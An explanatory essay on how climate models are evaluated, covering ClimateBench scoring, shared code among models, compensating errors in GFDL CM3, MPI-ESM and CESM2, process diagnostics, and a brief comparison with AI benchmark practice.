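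| Rainfall equals evaporation | Pre-industrial control | Within 0.05 mm a day |
| El Niño has a realistic strength | Pre-industrial control | Typical temperature swing of 0.5 to 1.4°C |
| Land warms more than ocean | Quadrupled carbon dioxide | 1.2 to 1.6 times as much |
| The Arctic warms more than the globe | Quadrupled carbon dioxide | At least 1.5 times as much |
| Aerosols cool the planet | Historical aerosols only | Forcing of −2.0 to −0.5 watts per square metre |

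The water limit is strict because evaporating even 0.05 mm of water a day takes about 1.45 watts per square metre, which is a lot of energy to leave unaccounted for. The climate sensitivity check is much looser. It accepts any value from 1 to 7°C, so it excludes only badly broken models. If a learned model doesn't produce a quantity, such as wind, the protocol marks the related check as not applicable.

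It is hard to say how many existing models would qualify, because few have published all the necessary data. Watson-Parris and colleagues could run at least some of the required checks on 60 CMIP6 models, but only seven had published everything needed for all of them, and only 12 had the aerosol run. Many models failed individual checks, notably those on energy balance and aerosol forcing. Watson-Parris and colleagues attribute these failures to known faults in the models, but they are less sure about the failures on ocean heat transport and on the link between tropical rainfall and the buoyancy of the air, where the pass mark may be too strict.

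#### Scores on the years after 2015

The second level compares models with observations from 2015 onwards. The CMIP6 historical runs end in 2014, so modellers could not have tuned those models to what followed. Nearly a third of all warming to date has occurred since then, which makes the comparison an unusually informative out-of-sample test. Developers of learned models must promise that they trained only on earlier data.

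A climate model cannot predict the year of each El Niño, so comparing a single run with the record would partly measure luck. The protocol therefore asks for at least three runs from slightly different starting points, and preferably ten. It scores them with the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, in a version that treats small and large sets of runs fairly:

CRPS = average distance from the runs to the observation − half the average distance between the runs

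A lower score is better. If a model's three runs give warming of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7°C and the observed value is 0.6°C, the average distance to the observation is 0.167 and the average distance between runs is 0.267. The score is the first number minus half the second, or 0.167 − 0.133 = 0.033. A second model whose three runs all gave 0.5°C would have the same average warming but a worse score, 0.1, because its runs vary too little.

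The protocol then converts the CRPS into a skill score, with the median CMIP6 model as the baseline. For global temperature, the scores of the 24 CMIP6 models with enough runs ranged from −2.6 to +0.7. Three of these models, CanESM5, UKESM1-0-LL and KACE-1-0-G, warmed too fast.

Watson-Parris and colleagues also scored two simple forecasts. One assumed no warming and scored between −1.5 and −1.8 on surface temperatures. The other took global warming from an energy-balance formula, fitted to observations up to 2014, and spread it over the map in a fixed pattern. It scored about +0.3 to +0.4, better than the median climate model. A forecast can therefore do well on recent temperatures with almost no representation of clouds, winds or ocean currents, which is a good reason not to treat a high temperature score as evidence about a model's mechanisms.

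Relative scores can also hide an error that all the models share. Satellites show that the planet's energy imbalance grew between 2015 and 2024, and every CMIP6 model predicted only about half of the increase. Yet their skill scores for this quantity were mostly close to 0, because each was about as wrong as the median model.

Some of this error may come from the forcing data. The runs leave out the 2020 limit on sulphur in ship fuel, which reduced pollution that cools the climate, and the 2022 Hunga Tonga eruption, which put water vapour into the stratosphere. Even a model with perfect physics would miss their effects, so the protocol could count gaps in the forcing data as model error. CMIP7's forcing data will include both.

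The ranking also depends on whether the score counts constant biases. The main score measures each run against its own 1985–2014 average, so a model that is always 2°C too warm is not penalized if it warms at the right rate. A second score includes such biases. NorESM2-LM leads on the first score, while NorESM2-MM and CESM2 lead on the second. Watson-Parris and colleagues prefer the first because the target for 2050 is a change, but that score rests on only 8 to 11 yearly values. They therefore publish uncertainty ranges and treat differences smaller than those ranges as ties.

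#### Past climates and borrowed futures

The third level tests models under conditions very different from today's. Every model has to simulate the Last Glacial Maximum, about 21,000 years ago, when the world was 5 to 7°C colder and the air contained about 190 parts per million of carbon dioxide. A model that is too sensitive makes the ice age too cold. CESM2, which has a sensitivity of about 5.2°C, did this, and the result helped researchers trace the problem to flaws in how it represented cloud droplets and ice.

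Two warmer periods are optional. In one, about 6,000 years ago, the Sahara was green, and models have to produce at least 0.5 mm more rain a day over North Africa in summer. Successive generations of climate models have simulated too dry a climate there. Evidence from pollen and old lake beds is much less precise than thermometer readings, but no modern record covers changes this large.

Learned models also face a "perfect-model" test. Developers train them on a physics-based model's simulation of the past, then use them to predict the future that the same model has already simulated. A learned model might succeed once by luck, so the protocol includes three physics-based models with sensitivities of about 2.3, 3.6 and 5.2°C, though only the last is compulsory. Passing would show that a learned model can extrapolate beyond its training data, but not that the simulated future resembles the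 real one.

The protocol gives each model a pass or fail on the entry checks, then a separate score for each variable and test. It doesn't combine these results into an overall rank, but the example scorecard lists the CMIP6 models in order of their average score, so readers can easily find a "winner".

Watson-Parris and colleagues expect modellers to start optimizing for the benchmark, possibly with AI systems that propose changes and check them against the scores. They plan to change some of the tests each year and to put an asterisk beside any model tuned on the reserved data. Each year's new observations also help, because no existing model could have been tuned on them.

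### Thirty models are not thirty votes

Agreement among models is weaker evidence than it would be if the models were independent. Modelling centres borrow code from one another, and a centre may submit several versions of its own model. Of the three models that warmed too fast in ClimateBench, UKESM1-0-LL and KACE-1-0-G both use the UK Met Office's atmosphere model, so their failures are hardly independent.

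Masson and Knutti (2011), in *Climate model genealogy*, looked for such relationships in the models' output. They grouped models by how similar their simulated temperature and rainfall were, without using information about the code. Models from the same institution ended up close together, as did successive versions of the same model and models that shared an atmosphere component.

*Climate Model Code Genealogy and Its Relation to Climate Feedbacks and Sensitivity* (Kuma, Bender and Jönsson, 2023) used published descriptions to trace the ancestry of 167 models, 114 of which had taken part in CMIP, and found 12 main families. Models in the same family often had similar climate properties. Weighting families instead of individual models removed part of the difference in sensitivity between CMIP5 and CMIP6, so some of the apparent change between generations came from how many models each family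 had in CMIP.

A simple formula shows how much this can matter. Suppose there are n models whose errors are equally large and that any two models' errors have a correlation of r. Averaging the models then reduces the error only as much as this number of independent models would:

effective number = n ÷ [1 + (n − 1) × r]

With 30 models and a correlation of 0.2, the effective number is 30 ÷ (1 + 29 × 0.2), or about 4.4. The typical error of the models' average is therefore 48% of a single model's error, compared with 18% if the models were independent. Adding another 30 models raises the effective number only to 4.7, and no number of models can raise it above 5.

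The 0.2 is only an illustration, and real correlations differ between variables and between pairs of models. Shared code is an imperfect guide to these correlations. Two centres may use the same formula because it is right, and then their agreement is not suspicious. Models with no code in common can still share an error if they use the same faulty forcing data or all have grids too coarse to resolve clouds. So researchers can use the family tree to find some false agreement, but not to confirm that the remaining agreement is real.

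### What AI benchmarks have and lack

AI developers also test many models on the same questions, and in some respects their job is easier than that of climate scientists. A coding benchmark can contain hundreds of problems with checkable answers, and a developer can run it again the same day, while climate scientists have to wait a year for each additional year of observations.

But many AI benchmarks have a weaker link between the score and the ability it is supposed to measure. For *Measuring What Matters* (Bean et al., 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language model benchmarks. Many set out to measure something broad, such as reasoning or harmlessness, without a clear or agreed definition. Only 16% used statistical methods to compare models, so in most cases readers couldn't tell whether a small lead was due to chance. ClimateBench has a narrower target and reports uncertainty for every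 score, though the link between its scores and models' accuracy for 2050 remains unproven.

Rankings also depend on the rules for entering. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) examines Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by asking people to choose between two anonymous answers. It reports that Meta privately tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4, and that developers could choose which results to make public. Suppose 27 versions are equally good and their scores differ only by random noise. The best score will be about two standard deviations too high on average, so publishing only that score makes the developer look better without any improvement in the model.

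Climate modellers can also try many versions in private, which is part of tuning. They have less to gain from it in ClimateBench, because the observations after 2015 didn't exist when they were building the CMIP6 models. AI testers can get a similar benefit by using problems written after a model's training data ends, as the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench does. The model can't have memorized the answers to these problems, but they may still resemble old ones, whereas an ice age is very different from the twentieth century.

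AI has no real equivalent of the DECK, in which every team must apply the same disturbance to its model and publish the response. One could be modeled on the experiment Bengio and colleagues described, in which researchers trained language models to sound warmer. Each developer could give its model the same extra training and report how its error rate changed. This would measure how the model responds to a change, which an ordinary benchmark score doesn't. The results would be harder to compare than in climate science, where quadrupling carbon dioxide is the same disturbance for every model, because the same thousand training examples might transform one language model and hardly affect another.

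The entry checks are harder still to copy, because a language model has no conserved quantity like energy. Testers could check for consistency instead, for example by asking separately for the probability of an event and of its opposite, which should add up to 1. A model could pass and still get both probabilities wrong, just as a climate model can conserve energy and simulate rain in the wrong place. Comparing language models with one another wouldn't show whether their answers are right either, because they learn from much of the same text and can share mistakes.

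## Climate models that match the record through errors that cancel

Even a climate model that shares no code with any other can match observations for the wrong reasons, because two of its errors may cancel. The best-documented example involves greenhouse gases, which warm the planet, and aerosols, which mostly cool it. Thermometers record only the net result, so a model that exaggerates both effects can reproduce past warming as well as one that gets both right.

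Kiehl (2007), in *Twentieth century climate model response and climate sensitivity*, found that the total human forcing in simulations of the twentieth century differed by a factor of two across a wide range of models, largely because the aerosol forcing differed by a factor of three. Models with a larger total forcing tended to have a lower climate sensitivity, meaning that they warmed less for a given forcing. This helps explain how models that disagreed about both forcing and sensitivity could still simulate similar warming.

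### Two invented models with the same past

An invented example shows why this matters for forecasts. Suppose two models calculate warming with the same simple formula:

warming = (greenhouse forcing + aerosol forcing) × warming per unit of forcing

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Greenhouse forcing so far (watts per square metre) | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Aerosol forcing so far | −0.8 | −1.5 |
| Warming per unit of forcing | 0.5°C | 0.733°C |
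| Warming so far | 2.2 × 0.5 = 1.1°C | 1.5 × 0.733 = 1.1°C |
| Warming once greenhouse forcing reaches 5.0 and aerosols halve | 4.6 × 0.5 = 2.3°C | 4.25 × 0.733 = 3.1°C |

Both models match the warming so far, so that record can't show which is more accurate. The IPCC's estimate of aerosol forcing can't either, because its range includes both −0.8 and −1.5 W/m². The models' forecasts differ by 0.8°C because the cancellation doesn't last. As clean-air rules reduce aerosols and carbon dioxide keeps accumulating, Model B loses the cooling that had hidden its strong response to greenhouse gases.

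Modellers need not have arranged such matches on purpose. Mauritsen and Roeckner (2020), in *Tuning the MPI‐ESM1.2 Global Climate Model*, think it unlikely that centres in general explicitly tuned their models to past warming, and note that later simulations show fewer signs of compensation than Kiehl's did. In the 2014 survey of modelling centres, 35% called twentieth-century warming an important target, while 30% said they would not consider it at all. The pairing also has clear exceptions. The review *Recent Advances in the Observation and Modeling of Aerosol-Cloud Interactions* lists an aerosol forcing of about −1.5 watts per square metre for two CMIP6 models, CESM2 and BCC-ESM1, but their sensitivities are 5.2 and 3.3°C.

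A correlation across models, strong or weak, can't show whether errors cancel within any one of them. Researchers have to change a model and observe the effect to find out.

### One rain threshold and three twentieth centuries

Scientists at the Geophysical Fluid Dynamics Laboratory (GFDL), a US government centre in Princeton, used a model called CM3 for an experiment on how pollution affects clouds. When air contains more aerosols, cloud water collects into more and smaller droplets. This makes the cloud brighter, and because small droplets merge into raindrops more slowly, the cloud may also hold more water and last longer. Both changes cool the planet.

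In a climate model, the strength of aerosol cooling depends partly on when clouds start to rain. In CM3, liquid clouds rain once their droplets reach a threshold radius, which modellers can adjust. A droplet with a radius of 10.6 micrometres holds about 5.5 times as much water as one of 6.0 micrometres. With the higher threshold, each droplet that pollution adds therefore lets a cloud hold much more water before it rains, so aerosols cool the planet more.

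Golaz, Horowitz and Levy (2013) built two alternatives to the standard model, CM3w and CM3c, with different cloud settings. They combined the settings so that each version still had the observed balance of incoming and outgoing energy. According to their conference abstract, *Cloud tunings in a coupled climate model*, all the settings lay within the range of other GFDL models. They then simulated the years 1860 to 2005 five times with each version and averaged the results.

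The three versions had nearly identical climates for 1981–2000. But the effect of aerosols on clouds differed by as much as 1.2 watts per square metre between them, so they warmed by very different amounts over the twentieth century. Only CM3w matched the temperature record, and anyone choosing a version by that record would have picked it. It warmed by 0.57°C, within the observed range of 0.53 to 0.59°C, while the standard version warmed by only 0.22°C and CM3c hardly warmed at all.

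Suzuki, Golaz and Stephens (2013), in *Evaluating cloud tuning in a climate model with satellite observations*, tested how CM3 forms rain at each of the three thresholds. They compared the model's statistics with satellite measurements that show both how large a cloud's droplets are and whether rain has begun to form. Suzuki and Jing (2017), in *Process-oriented evaluation of warm rain process in global models with satellite observations*, showed that the three versions' ranking on this test was the exact reverse of their ranking on how well they matched the historical record.

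| Version | Threshold radius | Twentieth-century warming | Rank by temperature trend | Rank by rain process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CM3w | 6.0 micrometres | 0.57°C | 1 | 3 |
| CM3 (standard) | 8.2 micrometres | 0.22°C | 2 | 2 |
| CM3c | 10.6 micrometres | About 0°C | 3 | 1 |

Suzuki and colleagues concluded that the model probably contained compensating errors. In CM3w, rain forms too soon, which weakens the cooling from aerosols and offsets another error. The experiment doesn't identify that error. CM3 might respond too weakly to greenhouse gases, or its aerosols might cool too much for a reason unrelated to the threshold.

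*Reducing the aerosol forcing uncertainty using observational constraints on warm rain processes* (Mülmenstädt, Nam and colleagues, 2020) describes a bias that could produce the second kind of fault. Small droplets also evaporate faster, which thins polluted clouds and offsets some of the cooling. Global models explicitly calculate how pollution delays rain, but they represent the faster evaporation implicitly at best. A model with this imbalance could simulate too much cooling even if its rain threshold were right.

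Suzuki and Jing report that rain also forms too fast in five models besides CM3, including a later GFDL atmosphere model.

### Correcting the rain

Mülmenstädt and colleagues tried the obvious remedy on another model, ECHAM-HAMMOZ, adjusting it until its rain agreed with satellite observations. They found that two reasonable corrections had opposite effects on the climate.

Outside the tropics, too much of the model's rain came from clouds made only of liquid water, which scientists call warm rain. The model calculates how fast cloud water turns into rain like this:

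rate = constant × γ × (cloud water)^2.47 ÷ (number of droplets)^1.79

The multiplier γ, which the standard model sets to 4, compensates for clouds being uneven within a grid box. The last term represents the effect of pollution. If the number of droplets doubles and nothing else changes, rain forms about 71% more slowly.

Mülmenstädt and colleagues did not change that last term. They reduced γ in some runs, and in others they stopped clouds from raining until the droplets reached a minimum size, much as CM3 does. Both changes brought the share of warm rain closer to the satellite record. But reducing γ weakened the aerosol cooling from extra cloud water relative to the cooling from more numerous droplets, while raising the size threshold strengthened it. The forcing from extra cloud water ranged from −0.47 to −0.65 watts per square metre across these runs.

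This is because the two changes affected different kinds of rain. Reducing γ mostly reduced heavier rain, which left less rain for pollution to suppress. The size threshold mostly reduced drizzle, and clouds then built up more water before they rained.

Mülmenstädt and colleagues call this problem equifinality, meaning that several settings reproduce the same present-day climate but respond differently to a disturbance. Counting rain and drizzle separately would resolve it in principle, because the size threshold corrects excess drizzle and a smaller γ corrects excess rain. In ECHAM-HAMMOZ, however, the two biases were so similar that measurement errors could easily hide which was larger. Nobody could therefore say whether correcting the rain process would increase or reduce the model's aerosol cooling.

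This also makes the CM3 result less conclusive. The 10.6-micrometre threshold matched the satellite observations best of the three, but a different change to the rain formula might have matched them equally well and produced less cooling. The satellite test therefore gives good reason to distrust CM3w but much weaker reason to trust CM3c.

The same fault affects how clouds respond to warming. As the air warms, some clouds that contained ice become liquid. Liquid clouds reflect more sunlight, and they last longer because they rain less readily. Both changes offset part of the warming. If a model's liquid clouds rain too easily, it underestimates this effect. In *An underestimated negative cloud feedback from cloud lifetime changes*, Mülmenstädt and colleagues (2021) made warm rain more realistic in one model, and the cooling feedback from longer-lived clouds became nearly three times as strong.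 They suggest that errors in simulated rain could bias cloud feedbacks by as much as the difference in sensitivity between CMIP5 and CMIP6.

*Cooling effect of clouds ‘underestimated’ by climate models, says new study* (Tandon, 2021), a Carbon Brief article, gives the history behind that comparison. Clouds in CMIP5 models contained too much ice that could turn into liquid, so the models exaggerated the cooling feedback. Many centres corrected the ice for CMIP6, and the sensitivity of their models rose. But the liquid clouds still rained too readily, an error that raises sensitivity. The excess ice may have offset this error. If so, correcting the ice alone improved the simulated clouds but made the projected warming less accurate.

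That explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Alejandro Bodas-Salcedo of the UK Met Office told Carbon Brief that other models would have to confirm a result from a single model, and even the improved model produced warm rain too often. But the explanation shows why modellers can be reluctant to replace a part they know to be faulty: if its error cancels another, a better part will make the whole model look worse.

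### Openly tuning a model to past warming

In 2013, scientists at the Max Planck Institute for Meteorology in Hamburg found programming errors in their atmosphere model that affected energy conservation and cloud cover. After they fixed the errors, the model's sensitivity roughly doubled to about 7°C. Even before the fix, the full climate model had simulated more warming than occurred over the twentieth century.

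The scientists reduced the model's sensitivity to about 3°C to match the temperature record, because they didn't want to restore the bugs and had no plans to add more aerosol cooling. Mauritsen and Roeckner published an unusually frank account of how they did it.

Measuring a model's sensitivity usually takes weeks or months of computing, so the team used a shortcut that took one night. They ran the model's atmosphere once with observed sea surface temperatures and once with the whole sea surface 4°C warmer. From the difference between the runs, they calculated how much more energy the planet lost per degree of warming. If the loss was half as large as in the old model, the sensitivity was about twice as high.

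The setting that was by far the most effective at lowering the model's sensitivity controlled how much air mixes into and out of shallow clouds as they rise. In the corrected model, low tropical clouds disappeared quickly in a warmer climate and let in more sunlight. Stronger mixing moistened a higher layer, where new clouds could make up for some of the loss. This change had no serious side effects, but others did; more ice in cold clouds, for instance, also lowered the sensitivity but made it hard to keep enough Arctic sea ice.

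The finished model has a sensitivity of about 2.8°C, and the average of 100 simulations follows the observed warming very well. That agreement is not independent evidence for the model, because the team tuned it to match the observed warming. Mauritsen and Roeckner did not constrain the individual feedbacks, which they say may differ from independent estimates. The total feedback could therefore be right even if several of the individual feedbacks are wrong.

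They also raise the possibility that other centres have quietly discarded very sensitive models. Nobody knows how often this happens. If it is common, published models agree with the record partly because of which models their developers chose to publish.

#### What if they had used aerosols instead?

Mauritsen and Roeckner also asked whether they could have kept the 7°C sensitivity and hidden it with stronger aerosol cooling. An approximate formula shows why this might work:

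warming so far ≈ forcing ÷ (extra energy lost to space per degree + heat drawn into the deep ocean per degree)

In their model, the two numbers in brackets are about 1.65 and 0.96 watts per square metre, or 2.61 in total. A sensitivity of 7°C reduces the first to 0.85 and the total to 1.81. The same forcing produces only about 44% more warming to date, although the long-run sensitivity is more than twice as high. The deep ocean delays much of the extra warming, so a fairly small change in past forcing can hide a large change in sensitivity.

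They tested the idea in a simple two-layer model of the surface and deep ocean. With a sensitivity of 7°C, the model warmed about 0.5°C too much. Strengthening the peak aerosol forcing from −0.65 to about −1.5 watts per square metre removed the excess. The model's planetary energy imbalance for 2011 was also reasonable, at 0.80 watts per square metre compared with an observed 0.71 ± 0.10.

But the simulated planet was too cold from the 1960s to the early 2000s. Aerosol cooling grew until the 1970s and then changed little, while greenhouse forcing kept rising, so the two could not cancel equally well in every decade. Several sensitive CMIP6 models have the same fault. GFDL's later model CM4.0 seems to be a related case. Winton and colleagues (2020) argue that it responds too strongly to greenhouse gases, and that an excessive response to aerosols and land use offset the extra warming until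 recent decades.

### An error that an ice age exposed

CESM2, a model developed at the US National Center for Atmospheric Research, passed the usual tests. It reproduced twentieth-century warming and matched observations better than its predecessor in many comparisons. Its clouds over the Southern Ocean contained more liquid water, which corrected a major fault in older models. But its climate sensitivity was above 5°C, compared with 2 to 4°C in earlier versions. Because its clouds were more realistic, the higher figure might have meant that the real climate was more sensitive than scientists had thought.

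Jiang Zhu and colleagues used the model to simulate the Last Glacial Maximum and reported in *Assessment of Equilibrium Climate Sensitivity of the Community Earth System Model* (2021) that the simulated climate cooled by more than 11°C. Physical evidence from the period suggests a cooling of 4.4 to 6.8°C.

Zhu, Otto-Bliesner and colleagues looked for the cause by replacing the new cloud formulas with older ones, one at a time (*LGM paleoclimate constraints inform cloud parameterizations and equilibrium climate sensitivity in CESM2*, 2022). They used a coarser grid and stopped each ice-age run after 100 years, before the simulated climate had fully cooled. The sensitivities below come from runs with a simplified ocean, which give somewhat higher values for CESM2.

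| Version of the atmosphere model | Ice-age cooling after 100 years | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| All new cloud formulas | 9.0°C | 6.1°C |
| Old formula for turbulence and shallow clouds | 8.9°C | 6.2°C |
| Old formula for cloud droplets and ice | 6.3°C | 4.3°C |
| Old formula for how ice crystals form | 5.9°C | 3.8°C |
| All old cloud formulas | 6.3°C | 3.7°C |

The turbulence formula made almost no difference, so the fault lay in how the model handled droplets and ice. Zhu and colleagues looked for a mistake in the new formulas rather than going back to the old ones, because the new ones had a better physical basis.

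They examined a limit on the number of ice crystals in a cloud, which other researchers had already flagged as a problem. Programmers had written it for an older scheme and had not updated it when they added a new way for ice to form. New ice could therefore increase the mass of ice in a cloud but not the number of crystals. The crystals became too large and fell out too quickly, leaving the clouds with too little ice.

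Removing the limit reduced the ice-age cooling to 6.9°C but produced about ten times too many crystals in some regions. Zhu and colleagues eliminated most of the excess by calculating the cloud processes every 75 seconds instead of every 600. With both changes, the cooling after 100 years was 6.4°C.

A full set of runs with the corrected model gave a sensitivity of 3.9°C, compared with 5.3°C for standard CESM2. The effect of aerosols on clouds also weakened, from −1.7 to −1.3 watts per square metre. Yet both versions reproduce the observed warming of about 1.1°C since 1850. They are close to a real Model A and Model B, because the standard version combines a stronger response to greenhouse gases with stronger aerosol cooling.

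The ice-age test could separate them because the simulated ice age had less carbon dioxide and much more ice, but no change in industrial aerosols to offset an exaggerated response.

Zhu and colleagues estimate that the corrected model would eventually cool by about 7.3°C, still slightly too much, and its pattern of sunlight reflected by clouds matches satellite observations a little less well than before. They chose the corrections partly by their effect on the simulated ice age, so the ice age is no longer an independent test of this version. They are now testing it on very warm periods, such as one about 50 million years ago.

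### Can better output data do the same job?

The ice-age run was itself a test of output. It revealed that something was wrong, and researchers swapped the cloud formulas only afterwards, to find out what. A defender of output tests could therefore argue that we should deal with cancelling errors by collecting results from conditions where the errors no longer cancel, and that recent years already provide some such results.

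Suppose that in both invented models greenhouse forcing rises from 3.0 to 3.5 watts per square metre and aerosol forcing shrinks by a tenth. Warming then goes from 1.1 to 1.39°C in Model A and from 1.1 to 1.58°C in Model B, a difference of almost 0.2°C after decades of agreement.

Watson-Parris and colleagues estimated how much the years from 2015 to 2025 could help. They used a very simple climate model with two unknowns, climate sensitivity and the strength of aerosol forcing. A simulation by NorESM2-LM, a full climate model, stood in for the real world, so they knew what would happen by 2050. They calculated which combinations of the two unknowns fitted the simulated temperatures.

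With data up to 2014, weak and strong pairs fitted about equally well, and the estimates of warming by 2050 spanned almost 1°C. Across three simulations, adding data from 2015–2025 reduced the variance of those estimates by 42 to 54%, which narrowed their range by roughly a quarter to a third. It also moved the central estimate to the right answer. Nearly all the information came from how warm the decade was compared with earlier ones, because the trend within the decade was too noisy to help much.

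This is good evidence that process tests aren't the only way to expose compensating errors. But Watson-Parris and colleagues acknowledge that they treated a single model as the truth, simplified the uncertainties and considered only the global average, and that regional changes will be harder to predict. The warmth of one decade is also a single number, which can count against a model that has warmed too much but can't reliably rank the models that remain.

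A further error could restore the match. Mauritsen and Roeckner point out that an uneven pattern of ocean warming can slow warming for decades without lowering the long-run sensitivity. If a model exaggerated this effect as well, it could match recent temperatures and still warm too much later.

ClimateBench's aerosol-only run is partly meant to detect models that match past warming through cancelling errors, but its passing range is so wide that Models A and B would both pass. Narrowing that range requires better evidence about how clouds respond to aerosols. *Challenges in global climate models to represent cloud response to aerosols* examines volcanic eruptions for this evidence, since they can add large amounts of aerosol while greenhouse gases hardly change.

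## Testing individual climate processes against observations

Large volcanic eruptions are rare, but scientists can also check how a model handles a single process by using ordinary weather, which can be observed at any time. Their main tool is the process diagnostic. *Process-Oriented Evaluation of Climate and Weather Forecasting Models* (Maloney, Gettelman and colleagues, 2019) defines it as a description of a specific process, or of behaviour that emerges from several processes, that is related to how well a model simulates an observed phenomenon.

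### How to make a process diagnostic

Tropical rain is a good example. Scientists start with the hypothesis that a rising storm cloud mixes with the air around it and, if that air is dry, loses water and buoyancy. Heavy rain should therefore need a moist atmosphere.

The next step is to express the hypothesis as a relationship between variables, in this case how average rainfall varies with the amount of water vapour in the column of air above a place, at a given temperature. Rain should stay light until the column reaches a certain humidity and then increase sharply.

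Scientists then draw this curve from measurements and from the model's output, and compare the two. If the model's rain picks up in air that is too dry, they have reason to suspect the formula for how clouds mix with their surroundings, though other parts of the rain scheme can also shift the curve. Maloney and colleagues show a GFDL model that reproduces the observed curve fairly well, and report that other models vary considerably.

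The timescale matters because the monthly averages that climate scientists have traditionally compared can hide errors. A model could get a month's rain right by drizzling on days that should have been dry. Measuring quantities close to the process itself also helps. A cloud with little water split into many droplets can reflect as much sunlight as a cloud with more water and fewer droplets, so a satellite that records only reflected sunlight can't show whether a model has the right kind of cloud.

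A diagnostic is only useful if the process it measures matters to the phenomenon. Comparing many models is one way to check this. The Madden–Julian oscillation is a region of heavy rain that travels slowly eastward through the tropics, with a cycle of 30 to 60 days. One hypothesis is that it moves because its winds moisten the air to the east and dry the air to the west. This effect depends on where the moisture already is. Among about 25 models, those with more realistic average moisture around Indonesia also simulated the rain's movement more realistically, with a correlation of about 0.8. This strongly supports the hypothesis but doesn't prove it, because a model with realistic moisture may also be better in other ways.

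### From chemistry models to a shared toolkit

An early organized effort was the Chemistry-Climate Model Validation activity, or CCMVal, which evaluated climate models that include atmospheric chemistry. In *Process-Oriented Evaluation of Earth System Model*, Eyring (2013) used CCMVal's results to argue that scientists should evaluate all climate models by their processes, and called for a shared repository of the necessary code. Programmers later built something similar to that repository from CCMVal's diagnostic software. The result was ESMValTool, a European software package for evaluating models, which at first mostly provided general performance scores. Maloney and colleagues cite a 2019 paper by Eyring and others on the field's need for more evidence about processes, and report that ESMValTool was starting to include such evidence.

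The remaining difficulty was getting the tests to the people who build models. University scientists invented diagnostics but had no regular way to get them into a modelling centre's daily work. They also tended to analyse published models, and by the time they finished, the centres were already building the next ones.

In 2015 the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) funded a task force to deal with this. Outside scientists got access to unfinished models at two centres, GFDL and the National Center for Atmospheric Research. More than 50 scientists took part, writing diagnostics for hurricanes, sea ice, soil moisture and much else. The task force's software runs the diagnostics on a candidate version of a model and shows the results beside observations on a web page, so developers can repeat the tests after every change. *Process-Oriented Diagnostics* (Neelin, Krasting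 and colleagues, 2023) reviews this experience and recommends common standards that the task force worked out with a similar project at the US Department of Energy.

### Replacing simulated clouds with observed ones

The study that O'Loughlin's group uses as its main example of component-level understanding is older than all this software. Gleckler, Randall and colleagues (1995), in *Cloud-radiative effects on implied oceanic energy transports*, examined 15 models from AMIP, the comparison of atmosphere models. These models had no ocean currents, but their output implied how much heat the currents would have to carry. If the atmosphere keeps adding heat to one part of the ocean, currents must take it elsewhere. Adding up the heat from the South Pole northward gives the flow across any latitude:

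heat carried north across a latitude = total heat entering the ocean south of it

Before adding, researchers subtract the global average from every location, so that no heat is left over at the North Pole.

An invented example shows how clouds can reverse the flow. It divides the world into three bands of equal area and gives the heat entering the ocean in petawatts (million billion watts).

| Band | Realistic clouds | Tropical clouds too bright | The same, minus the average |
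|---|---|---|---|
| Southern | −1.0 | −1.0 | +0.1 |
| Tropical | +2.2 | −1.1 | 0.0 |
| Northern | −1.2 | −1.2 | −0.1 |

With realistic clouds, the southern band loses 1.0 petawatts, so the ocean has to carry that much heat south. In the faulty model, tropical clouds reflect an extra 3.3 petawatts, or about 20 watts per square metre of the band. The southern band appears to gain heat, so the ocean has to carry 0.1 petawatts north, away from the pole. Errors of this size were common. PCMDI, the US research programme that analysed AMIP, compared 25 of the models with satellite data and found that most exaggerated the cooling effect of tropical clouds by tens of watts per square metre.

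Gleckler and colleagues adjusted each model's heat transport by the difference between its simulated cloud effect on sunlight and the effect satellites measured. This corrected the transport in most of the models. Simply comparing the models' surface heating with observations would have missed the problem, because the heating was generally within the observations' very large uncertainty.

Later work made the diagnosis less certain. In 1998 James Hack found that a newer American model implied a better heat transport than its predecessor mainly because of weaker evaporation from the tropical ocean, not better clouds. Gleckler (2004), in *On the Sensitivity of Atmospheric Model Implied Ocean Heat Transport*, therefore repeated the exercise on 17 more recent simulations, this time replacing either the sunlight reaching the sea or the heat lost through evaporation with observed estimates. Gleckler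 and Taylor, in *Implied Ocean Heat Transports in Recent AGCM Simulations*, report that each replacement produced a flow of heat toward both poles. Most of the models had too little sunlight reaching the tropical ocean and too much evaporation from it.

The 1995 result still shows that cloud errors were large enough to reverse the flow of heat, but not that they were the only cause or even the main one, because correcting evaporation could also fix the flow. A modeller who adjusted the clouds until the heat flowed the right way might just have hidden the error in evaporation. Gleckler similarly writes that a model's surface heating could be plausible for the wrong reasons.

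### El Niño in nine steps

Replacing one part of a calculation is hard when each part of the phenomenon affects the next in a loop. El Niño, the warming of the eastern tropical Pacific that returns every few years, is an example. In *Testing and improving ENSO models by process using transfer functions*, MacMynowski and Tziperman (2010) note that El Niño's average period ranged from 2 to 10 years in leading models, and that modellers often couldn't tell which parameter to change. They warn that changing the wrong one might produce the right result for the wrong reason.

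*Process-based analysis of climate model ENSO simulations* (Linz, Tziperman and MacMartin, 2014) divides the loop into nine processes, chosen with the help of a theory called the recharge oscillator. When the eastern Pacific is warm, the winds along the equator change. This pushes the boundary between warm surface water and cold deep water further down in the east, so the water that rises there is warmer than usual and the surface warms further. The winds also drive water away from the equator, so the layer of warm water gradually thins, cold water gets closer to the surface and the warming ends.

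For each process, Linz and colleagues measured how the output responds to the input at different timescales, using a tool from control engineering called a transfer function:

transfer function at a frequency = variation that input and output share ÷ variation in the input

The result consists of a gain, which is the strength of the response, and a phase, which shows whether the input or the output changes first. An ordinary correlation mixes all timescales, so a strong slow response can hide a weak fast one. Linz and colleagues applied the method to simulations of 300 to 1,000 years from five models and, where they could, compared the results with about 20 years of ocean buoy data.

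The clearest case of cancelling errors involved two versions of GFDL's model. In the older version, CM2.1, the winds away from the equator responded more weakly to warm water than in the newer one, ESM2M, but the flow of water away from the equator responded more strongly to those winds. Since the second process acts on the output of the first, the strengths of their responses, or gains, multiply. For example, gains of 0.5 and 2.0 give the same combined response as gains of 1.0 and 1.0. These numbers are illustrative, but the two models' combined responses were nearly identical, so testing only the combined response would not have revealed the errors.

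At least one version must therefore contain errors that cancel each other out. Linz and colleagues couldn't tell which, because there were too few measurements of currents below the surface.

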